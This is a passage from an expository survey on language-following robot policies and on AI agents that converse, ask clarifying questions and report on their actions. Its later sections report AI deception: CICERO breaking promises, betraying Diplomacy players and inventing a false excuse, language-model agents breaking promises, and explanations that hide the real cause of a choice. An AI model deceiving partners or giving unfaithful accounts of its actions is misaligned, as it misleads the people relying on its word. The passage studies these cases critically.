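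Wulff and Cangelosi's tasks also depended less on words. In Fang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 completed 71.6% of LIBERO's long tasks with no instruction. Watts and Cui were looking for the worst cases. They compared 426 pairs of wordings for π0.5 and found a significant difference of at least 18 points in 44% of the pairs from tasks it had been fine-tuned on, compared with 5% of the pairs from other tasks. Both studies can be right, because particular words can ruin a task even though an average synonym changes the predicted movement only slightly.

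Wulff and Cangelosi's results for π0.5 also need more caution than those for GR00T, because their quick estimate agreed closely with full patching in GR00T (correlation 0.95) but hardly at all in π0.5 (0.09). Their method also could not show whether a response to "left" was correct, since they compared every prediction with the original demonstration.

The words that cause failures are hard to predict. "Hot plate" may fail because it contains "plate", the name of a different object in LIBERO. But "fire up the stove" worked every time on a task where "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0.5's success rate by 56 points, and changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised π0's by 44 points.

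Other studies find that some rewordings matter much more than others. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) describes a robot that has to pick up the bowl next to a ramekin. Changing the verb or the word order left success at 98% to 99% on this and three similar tasks, but synonyms for "ramekin" reduced it to 12.8%. With invented words in place of "ramekin", success was 70.9%, so unfamiliar wording can't be the whole problem. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) tested three models that predict how the scene will change as well as how to move. Their success rates differed by an average of 12.2 points between two equivalent descriptions of the same placement. For putting mustard to the right of a box, one wording worked in 20 of 24 runs and the other in two.

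Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied where a model fails when an instruction is reworded. Rewording the instructions cut the success rate of a small model called VLA-Adapter from 98.2% to 46.8%. The movement it predicted was still closest to the one for the correct task 67.5% of the time, against 10% by chance. When they replaced one set of internal values, just before the last stage of choosing a movement, with the set produced by the original wording, success in a sample of reworded tasks rose from 60% to 96%. The model still represented the right task, but the part that chose the movement handled the reworded version badly.

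### Remedies

Researchers have tried changing the training data, the training objective, the wording of the instruction and the network's calculations while the robot is moving. They have tested only three of the remedies in the table on real robots.

| Remedy | Result | Where tested |
|---|---|---|
| More instructions for each scene (Hou and Zhao) | 0% to 28% on five changed tasks | Simulation |
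| Training that rewards use of the words (Lian and colleagues) | 2 of 30 to 9 of 30 with a block of a new colour | Simulation and a real arm |
| Rules for rephrasing (Watts and Cui) | 93.6% to 97.8% on fine-tuned tasks | Simulation |
| Reading the instruction separately from the image (Yin and Zhang) | 46.8% to 70.9% on reworded instructions | Simulation |
| Guidance that strengthens the whole instruction (Fang and colleagues) | 13.2% to 21.7% on counterfactual instructions | Simulation and a real arm |
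| Guidance that separates the two routes (Zhang and colleagues) | 16.6% to 40.8% with moved objects | Simulation |
| Two demonstrations of each alternative task (Fang and colleagues) | 3 of 40 to 22 of 40 on counterfactual instructions | A real arm |

Training on more instructions for each scene addresses the cause directly, but the gains shrank as the number of tasks grew. After training on one changed task, π0.5's success at it rose from 3.75% to 90%, which Hou and Zhao attribute to memorisation. Training on six tasks together gave the 28% in the table. When they added LIBERO's 40 original tasks, success on the same five tasks fell to 4%. Guo and colleagues found that using five wordings per task instead of one raised intent scores from 41.5% to 53.0% when both the layout and the words were new, but brought no consistent gain on new combinations of words alone. They did not try adding more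 varied layouts.

A better vision-language model did not fix the problem either. Qwen3-VL correctly answered 19 of the 20 questions Guo and colleagues asked about the objects in one type of scene, compared with 3 for the fine-tuned π0.5. But a robot model built on Qwen3-VL had an intent score of only 6.3% once the objects changed places.

**Rewarding use of the words.** Lian and colleagues added a term to the training objective that compares the policy with one that has only the image:

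log π(a | image, words) − log p(a | image)

If the image alone gives a movement a probability of 0.5 and the words raise it to 0.9, the term is log 1.8, or about 0.59. If the words change nothing, it is 0. The researchers approximate it by how well the model can recover the instruction from its internal representation of the movement. With this method, success on one simulated benchmark rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, and a real arm picking up vegetables succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts, up from 71. But when Guo and colleagues tried the method in their ambiguous scenes, intent scores stayed at 6.3% with swapped objects and fell from 31.1% to 18.6% with new combinations of words.

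Watts and Cui rewrite requests to suit the robot model π0 without changing the model itself. They recorded how well π0 did with thousands of phrasings, and a language model turned the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". Before the robot moves, another language model rewrites the request to fit the rules. On 12 tasks that weren't used to write the rules, the success rate rose by 16% to 27% of its previous level, or roughly four to seven percentage points, since π0 had succeeded only about a quarter of the time. For π0.5, the rules helped on tasks from its fine-tuning and made no difference on others. Rewriting also can't help when the words don't affect what the robot does or when the object has moved.

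Yin and Zhang's method addresses the same weakness by changing the model itself. A separate language model reads the instruction without seeing the image, and the part that chooses movements learns from scratch to use its output. The method raised success on reworded instructions from 4.5% to 49.1% in SmolVLA, but only from 73.6% to 75.6% in π0.5.

**Guidance during movement.** Fang and colleagues compute two movements at each step, one with the instruction (a₁) and one without it (a₀), and exaggerate the difference:

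a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

Suppose the image alone would send the hand 4 cm to the left, towards the familiar mug, and the instruction reduces this to 1 cm. Multiplying that 3 cm change by ω = 1.5, the value used for π0.5, gives −4 + 1.5 × 3 = 0.5, so the hand moves half a centimetre to the right. The best version uses a second model, trained on images alone, to supply a₀, the movement predicted without the instruction. On a real arm, it raised success by an average of 17.2 points.

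Guidance that exaggerates the effect of the words can also strengthen a wrong response to them. Zhang and colleagues found that when alphabet soup had been moved, π0.5 reached for it 5 times in 50 with this guidance and 21 times without it, because the guided arm went more often to the soup's old place. Guidance also lowered success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%. Guo and colleagues had worse results with similar guidance in their own scenes. They argue that when a scene allows many tasks, the prediction without words is little more than a guess, so the difference between the predictions with and without words is mostly noise.

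Zhang and colleagues' alternative treats the two routes separately. At each step of generating a movement, it changes the network's prediction v to

v + 5v₁ − v₂

where v₁ is the contribution of the route through the image and v₂ that of the direct route. They measure each by blocking the route and seeing how much v changes. The arm had never reached for the milk in 50 attempts after they moved it, and now it did so in 46. Success on the original tasks fell only slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. There was no gain for a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name the model did not reliably link to the right object in the image.

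**Counterfactual examples.** Training on counterfactual examples shows the model that the same scene can call for different movements. CAST (Glossop and others, 2025) creates these examples by pairing scenes already in the training data with other instructions and matching movements. Fang and colleagues tested the effect of a few new demonstrations on a real arm. They gave the model π0.5 twenty demonstrations of one main task in each scene and none, one or two of each alternative task. The table gives the combined results for four alternatives, with ten attempts at each.

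| Demonstrations of each alternative | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| One | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Two | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations helped more than guidance alone, and combining demonstrations with guidance worked best. With no demonstrations, three of the four alternatives never succeeded, with or without guidance. Fang and colleagues note that guidance can't create a skill the model lacks.

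## Agents that ask, answer and report

A robot that could carry out any instruction might still be hard to work with. It might bring one of two red mugs without checking which you wanted, and if it broke the mug on the way, it couldn't tell you. To hold a conversation, an agent also has to keep track of what its partner knows, ask when an instruction is ambiguous, and describe its own plans and actions truthfully.

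### One request, turn by turn

According to Clark and Brennan, what a speaker says becomes a contribution to the conversation only when the listener gives evidence of having understood it. In one of their examples, a man asks a woman whether she has a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers "no". He could tell from her question that she hadn't understood yet, and from her answer that she now had.

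According to *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), people work together to settle what a phrase refers to. The speaker offers a simple phrase such as "the red mug". If it doesn't work, the two people repair, expand or replace it until both accept it, with as little joint effort as possible. The listener usually accepts a phrase just by carrying on.

Suppose a person in the hall asks a robot at the sink for the red mug. The robot's camera shows two, one with a chipped rim. The person can't see the sink and may think there is only one red mug, so "Which one?" would be a confusing reply. A clearer reply would include the missing information: "There are two red mugs here, and one is chipped. Which would you like?"

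If a robot singles out a chipped mug and the person replies, "The other one," a policy that receives only the latest instruction and camera image could not tell what "other" refers to, because it would have no record of what the robot said.

When the robot says, "The plain one, OK," and reaches for it, the person can tell what the robot understood early enough to correct a mistake. If the person says nothing, the robot can treat the silence as acceptance.

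Then the mug slips and breaks. The person may have heard a crash but doesn't know what caused it. The robot should say, "I dropped the plain mug and it broke. Shall I bring the chipped one?" If it brought the chipped mug without explaining why, the person would reasonably conclude that it had ignored the request.

### When a question is worth asking

Questions take up the other person's time, so a robot shouldn't ask about everything. Suppose a robot gets a reward of +1 for bringing the right mug and −1 for the wrong one, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 from the reward but always gets a clear answer. If the robot's best guess has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if it guesses and 0.9 if it asks. It should therefore ask whenever p is below 0.95.

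An agent trained by reward can learn this rule only if asking a question is one of its possible actions and someone answers during training. BabyAI's six actions don't include asking a question. The robot's probability estimate also has to be realistic, because a robot that is wrongly 99% sure won't ask.

KnowNo (Ren and others, 2023) is a method for deciding when a robot should ask a person for help. A language model proposes several next steps and gives each a probability. The designers collect examples in which they know the right step, then choose a threshold that the right step clears in, for example, 85% of cases. The robot then discards every step below the threshold. If one step remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

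A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave may find a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both are above a threshold of 0.2, so the robot asks which one to use. The 85% guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the examples used to set the threshold, so it may not carry over from an office kitchen to a family's.

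Even a robot that asks good questions will sometimes misunderstand and need correcting. *Grounding*, a chapter on dialogue systems, treats this as problem solving in which the system has to refine and confirm its interpretation, or rephrase what it said, without derailing the conversation. Kim, Islam and Goel describe SAMI, an agent that does some of this, in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). SAMI has suggested contacts to more than 11,000 online students at Georgia Tech. In one example, a student writes that they work in Atlanta but were born in Seoul, and SAMI records Seoul as their location. When the student objects, a second layer of software traces the error to the step that extracted facts from the post, corrects the record and tells the student what went wrong.

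### Half a map each

Language models have learned from vast numbers of human conversations, so one might expect them to be good at building common ground. *The Collaboration Gap* tested 32 of them on the split mazes described earlier, which were 6 × 6 grids with about half the squares hidden from each partner. The score was

(a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still left at the end. A pair that gets within two steps of the goal on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

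The researchers also had each model solve the mazes alone, once with the full map and once with the two half-maps. Half the models were nearly perfect with the full map, and about a third did significantly worse when combining the two halves. When each model worked with a copy of itself, virtually all did worse. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the conversation, not from combining the maps.

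One pair of grok-3 agents failed because they used different coordinate orders. The first agent wrote the row first but didn't say so, and its partner put the column first. When the first agent called (1,2) open, its partner took that to mean a square that was a wall on its own map. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so the opening messages didn't expose the mistake, but asking which number was the row would have fixed it.

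Two weak models did much better when OpenAI's o3 wrote just the first message and a weak model then took over. At that point o3 had only half the map, so it couldn't have passed on the solution. It began by defining a coordinate system, stating the starting position and asking for the squares it couldn't see, while the weaker gpt-4.1-mini explained only what the symbols on the map meant. Bringing o3 in later helped less the longer the two weak models had been talking.

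When people talk with robots, the person usually speaks first and rarely begins by defining terms, so a robot that adopts the person's format is likely to adopt their ambiguities too.

### Messages from a menu

An agent can talk usefully with people without any general command of English, as an algorithm called S# (pronounced "S sharp") showed in 2018. It played games in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted not to. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used a version with these payoffs:

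| Your choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30 | 0 |
| Defect | 37 | 17 |

After each round, the game continues with probability 0.8. If you cooperate until your partner defects and then defect for good, you average 30/(1 − 0.8) = 150 points against a partner who does the same, and 68 against one who always defects. If you always defect, you average 105 and 85 against the same two partners. Cooperating is better if you think there is more than a 17/62 chance, about 27%, that your partner will cooperate. A message can change your estimate of that chance without changing the payoffs.

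Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, built S# from an algorithm that chooses among a set of strategies, called experts. One expert, for example, might try to teach S#'s partner to share fairly. S# follows an expert for a few rounds, compares the results with its estimate of the achievable payoff, and switches if another expert looks better. Each expert has its own rules for choosing messages from a fixed list, so S#'s messages reflect the strategy it is following. When its partner proposes a plan, S# favours experts that fit the plan.

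S# played with people in several studies with 220 participants in total. In the last one, 66 people played three games without being told whether their partner was a person or a program. Neither pairs of people nor people playing with S# cooperated often without messages, but mutual cooperation doubled for both kinds of pair when the players could exchange them. Many players couldn't tell S# from a person, although it used more threats and people used more praise.

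Pairs of S# agents cooperated more than pairs of people. In a preprint of the same paper, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) attributed this to two human habits. Many people stopped cooperating after cooperation was working, which almost always left them worse off, and a sizable share broke verbal commitments. S# usually carried out the plans it proposed. The researchers estimated that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had behaved like S# in both respects.

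However, the people had to choose from the same 19 messages as S#, so S# never had to interpret a sentence that its designers hadn't written. The study is good evidence that honest signals help people cooperate with machines, but not that S# could follow a conversation.

Anwar and Georgalos removed that restriction in an experiment with 234 people. Some played with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and others with another person, and every group except one could chat freely. People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds with no chat, 84% when they could chat once before each game and 85% when they could chat before every round. When people could chat before every round with a human partner, their cooperation rate was about 8 points lower than with GPT-5.2. The model cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, which probably explains why chatting once per game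 worked about as well as chatting before every round. People nearly always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half their threats when their partner defected.

Agents can win people's cooperation without being completely honest, though. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes an experiment in which 1,152 people played a game with language-model agents that were selfish, cooperative or fair. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate as much as they did with other people, and these agents sometimes broke promises they had made before the game.

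### How CICERO joined its plans to its words

CICERO, which Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, had to hold open-ended conversations with several people at once. In the game, seven players control European powers and negotiate in private, then submit their moves simultaneously. Their promises are not binding. CICERO combined a planner that chose moves with a language model that wrote messages (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). It linked the two with an "intent", a list of planned moves for CICERO and for the player it was writing to.

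The language model learned from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games, but the games contained no record of what each writer was planning. The moves players finally made were a poor guide to their plans, because players lie and change their minds. The researchers therefore trained another model to predict moves from conversations, using only cases where players seemed truthful. They used this model to label every message with the moves the message implied, and in a small test the labels fitted the messages 97% of the time. The language model then learned to write each message from the conversation, the state of the board and the label.

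During a game, the planner supplied the intent, and the language model's message depended on it. If the plan was to take Bulgaria with Italy's help, the model might write to Italy, "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

Conversations also affected the plan, because the planner used them to predict what other players would do. It gave each possible move a a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

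where τ(a) is how likely a person would be to make that move after such a conversation, Q(a) is how much the move is worth to the player, and λ sets how much the human pattern counts. Suppose an ally has promised support, so τ is 0.8 for supporting and 0.2 for attacking, but attacking is worth 0.05 more. With λ at 0.1, the planner puts the chance of an attack at 29%. With λ at 0.02, self-interest counts for more and the chance rises to 75%. CICERO had no separate lie detector during play. It was suspicious of a promise to the extent that breaking it would pay.

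Experts rated messages that the language model wrote for 126 situations, before any filtering.

| What the language model received | Fits the board | Fits CICERO's plan | Notably better than an average person's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| The conversation and the board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| The conversation, the board and the intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Several filters then removed bad messages. One caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the intent and discarded 24% of all messages in the process. If the two tests are comparable, roughly 3% of the messages that got past this filter still contradicted the intent. Another filter blocked messages that would hurt CICERO's prospects, such as one that told a player about an attack on them.

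CICERO played 40 online games against 82 people who hadn't been told that one of the players was a program. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

### Whether CICERO kept its word

Bakhtin and colleagues describe CICERO as "largely honest and helpful". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *AI Deception* with examples from the game records. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England protection if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. In other games it attacked players it had agreed not to fight.

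CICERO's design makes such cases unsurprising. The intent kept each message close to the plan at that moment, but CICERO replanned whenever it sent or received a message and could then abandon what it had promised. When it chose its final move, consistency with the conversation earned only a small bonus, 0.003 × log τ(a). If the conversation made a promised move 100 times as likely as a betrayal, the promised move's bonus was larger by 0.003 × 4.6, or about 0.014. A win is worth 1, so a betrayal that improved CICERO's prospects by 0.015 would outweigh that difference. The promise to England was also conditional, and a list of moves can't express a condition, so the filter probably had nothing to check it against.

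Park and colleagues chose their examples to show what CICERO could do, so the examples aren't evidence of how often it did those things. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured the frequency in 24 new games with 69 human players. Software extracted the moves that each message committed its sender to and compared them with the sender's final orders.

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken commitments detected |
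|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 1.5% |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 1.2% |
| CICERO to person | 6,960 | 0.8% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 0.6% |

By this measure, CICERO broke its word less often than people did. But only about half the broken promises the software flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. It also missed broken alliances, because "let's work together" doesn't name a move. The figures are reasonable evidence that CICERO wasn't unusually dishonest about specific moves, but weak evidence about the longer betrayals that Park and colleagues describe.

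The players, however, marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. This time the researchers had told them that a computer was playing, and they were poor judges of lies anyway, correctly identifying only five in the messages they sent one another. Players also lied to CICERO 273 times and to other people 45 times, although they sent CICERO only about twice as many messages.

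CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but its words seem to have contributed little. Its suggestions changed a person's planned move 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from people. The researchers also ran 180 games among seven copies of CICERO and let three of the copies communicate. The most useful kind of message gained a player an estimated 0.2 supply centres (the territories that decide the game), and the true effect could have been zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. CICERO's high scores are therefore weak evidence that it negotiated well.

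### Fast policies that take in sentences

CICERO's human opponents had five minutes to negotiate each turn, but a driver who hears "watch out, on your left" has about a second. A large language model may take several seconds to choose an action, as GPT-6 Astra did in the MotorMind tests, while a small policy trained by reward can act many times a second. Some robots deal with this by pairing a slow planner with a fast controller. Srikanth, Bhatt and colleagues, whose paper is also in the *ToM4AI 2026* volume, instead trained a fast policy to take in sentences directly:

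1. A language model writes many versions of the messages that a partner might send.
2. A ready-made network turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, and a second network learns to compress this list into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the original.
3. The policy receives the compressed message along with its observation and learns from reward what to do with it.

The large language model is needed only in the first step. Sentences with the same meaning should produce similar numbers even when they are worded differently, so the policy can respond to phrasings that were not in its training data.

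The researchers tested this in two simulations. In one, the policy lands a spacecraft while avoiding danger zones it can't observe. In the other, it drives on a motorway and has to avoid vehicles that are merging, without knowing what they intend to do. A scripted partner tells it where the danger zones are or which side a vehicle is coming from.

| Task | Numbers per message | Average reward with messages | Average reward without messages |
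|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 2 | −3.36 | −7.40 |
| Merging | 32 | 18.17 | 13.98 |

The gains are moderate. If the scores follow a bell curve, an attempt with messages would outscore one without them about 63% of the time in landing and 59% in merging. No people took part, and the scripted partner was always right. The researchers note that real messages may be mistaken or deceptive and plan to add a way to filter them. The policy also can't reply, so it couldn't ask whose left a message meant.

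Ravanbakhsh and Moradi (2026), in *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue*, kept the language model running but called it only at intervals or when something important changed. Their simulated team has two drones and two ground robots. The language model turns an instruction, such as one to avoid a chemical spill in the north, into a structured list of priorities and hazards. One learned policy uses the list to choose a strategy for each robot, and others choose the individual movements. All four robots share a record of what they have found.

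| System | Victims rescued | Area covered |
|---|---|---|
| One level of policy, no language | 55–62% | 63.4% |
| Two levels, no language | 65–70% | 78.2% |
| Two levels with language | 88–92% | 92.5% |

Part of this gain must come from the information in the instructions, which told the robots where to look and what to avoid. The system changed its strategy correctly after 70% to 72% of new instructions. The version without language did so about 50% of the time, so many of these changes would probably have happened without the instructions. Performance fell to 62% of its normal level without language and to 55% without the shared record, which suggests that the robots depended at least as much on one another's findings as on the operator's words.

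Ravanbakhsh and Moradi mention human operators but describe no participants, and they ran their tests in a two-dimensional simulation. They also designed the robots to summarise their findings and ask about unclear instructions, but didn't test either ability.

### When the explanation isn't the cause

In systems like these, one part talks and another acts, so the part that talks may not have access to the reason for an action. Park and colleagues describe a game in which CICERO's servers failed for ten minutes. When CICERO came back, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Its language model had learned from messages that people wrote, and people do leave games to take calls. An intent contained only moves, so it couldn't include the real cause. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limited their control over CICERO's explanations.

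Other explanations are harder to judge. When CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite an agreement, it told the Russian player that it had expected Russia to betray it. This may be true, since the planner did predict other players' moves, or it may be a typical excuse from the human games. To find out, someone would have to look up the probability that the planner had given to a Russian attack, which isn't in the messages.

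The rescue robots could have the same problem. Suppose one turns back because of a habit its movement policy learned in training, and the language model then writes the report from the shared record. If the record lists a fire nearby, the model could easily write "I turned back because of the fire," which would be false.

Using one network for both speech and action doesn't guarantee that an agent's explanations of its actions are true. Park and colleagues cite a test in which a language model guessed who had committed a crime and gave elaborate reasons. Measurements showed that the suspects' race had influenced its choice, but the reasons didn't mention race.

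Wongkamjan and colleagues could check CICERO's promises because Diplomacy records every order. Checking a robot's explanation of its own choice takes an experiment. If a robot says it took the left mug because it was nearer, the experimenter can move the right mug so that it is nearer and repeat the request with nothing else changed. If the robot still takes the left mug, distance wasn't the reason.
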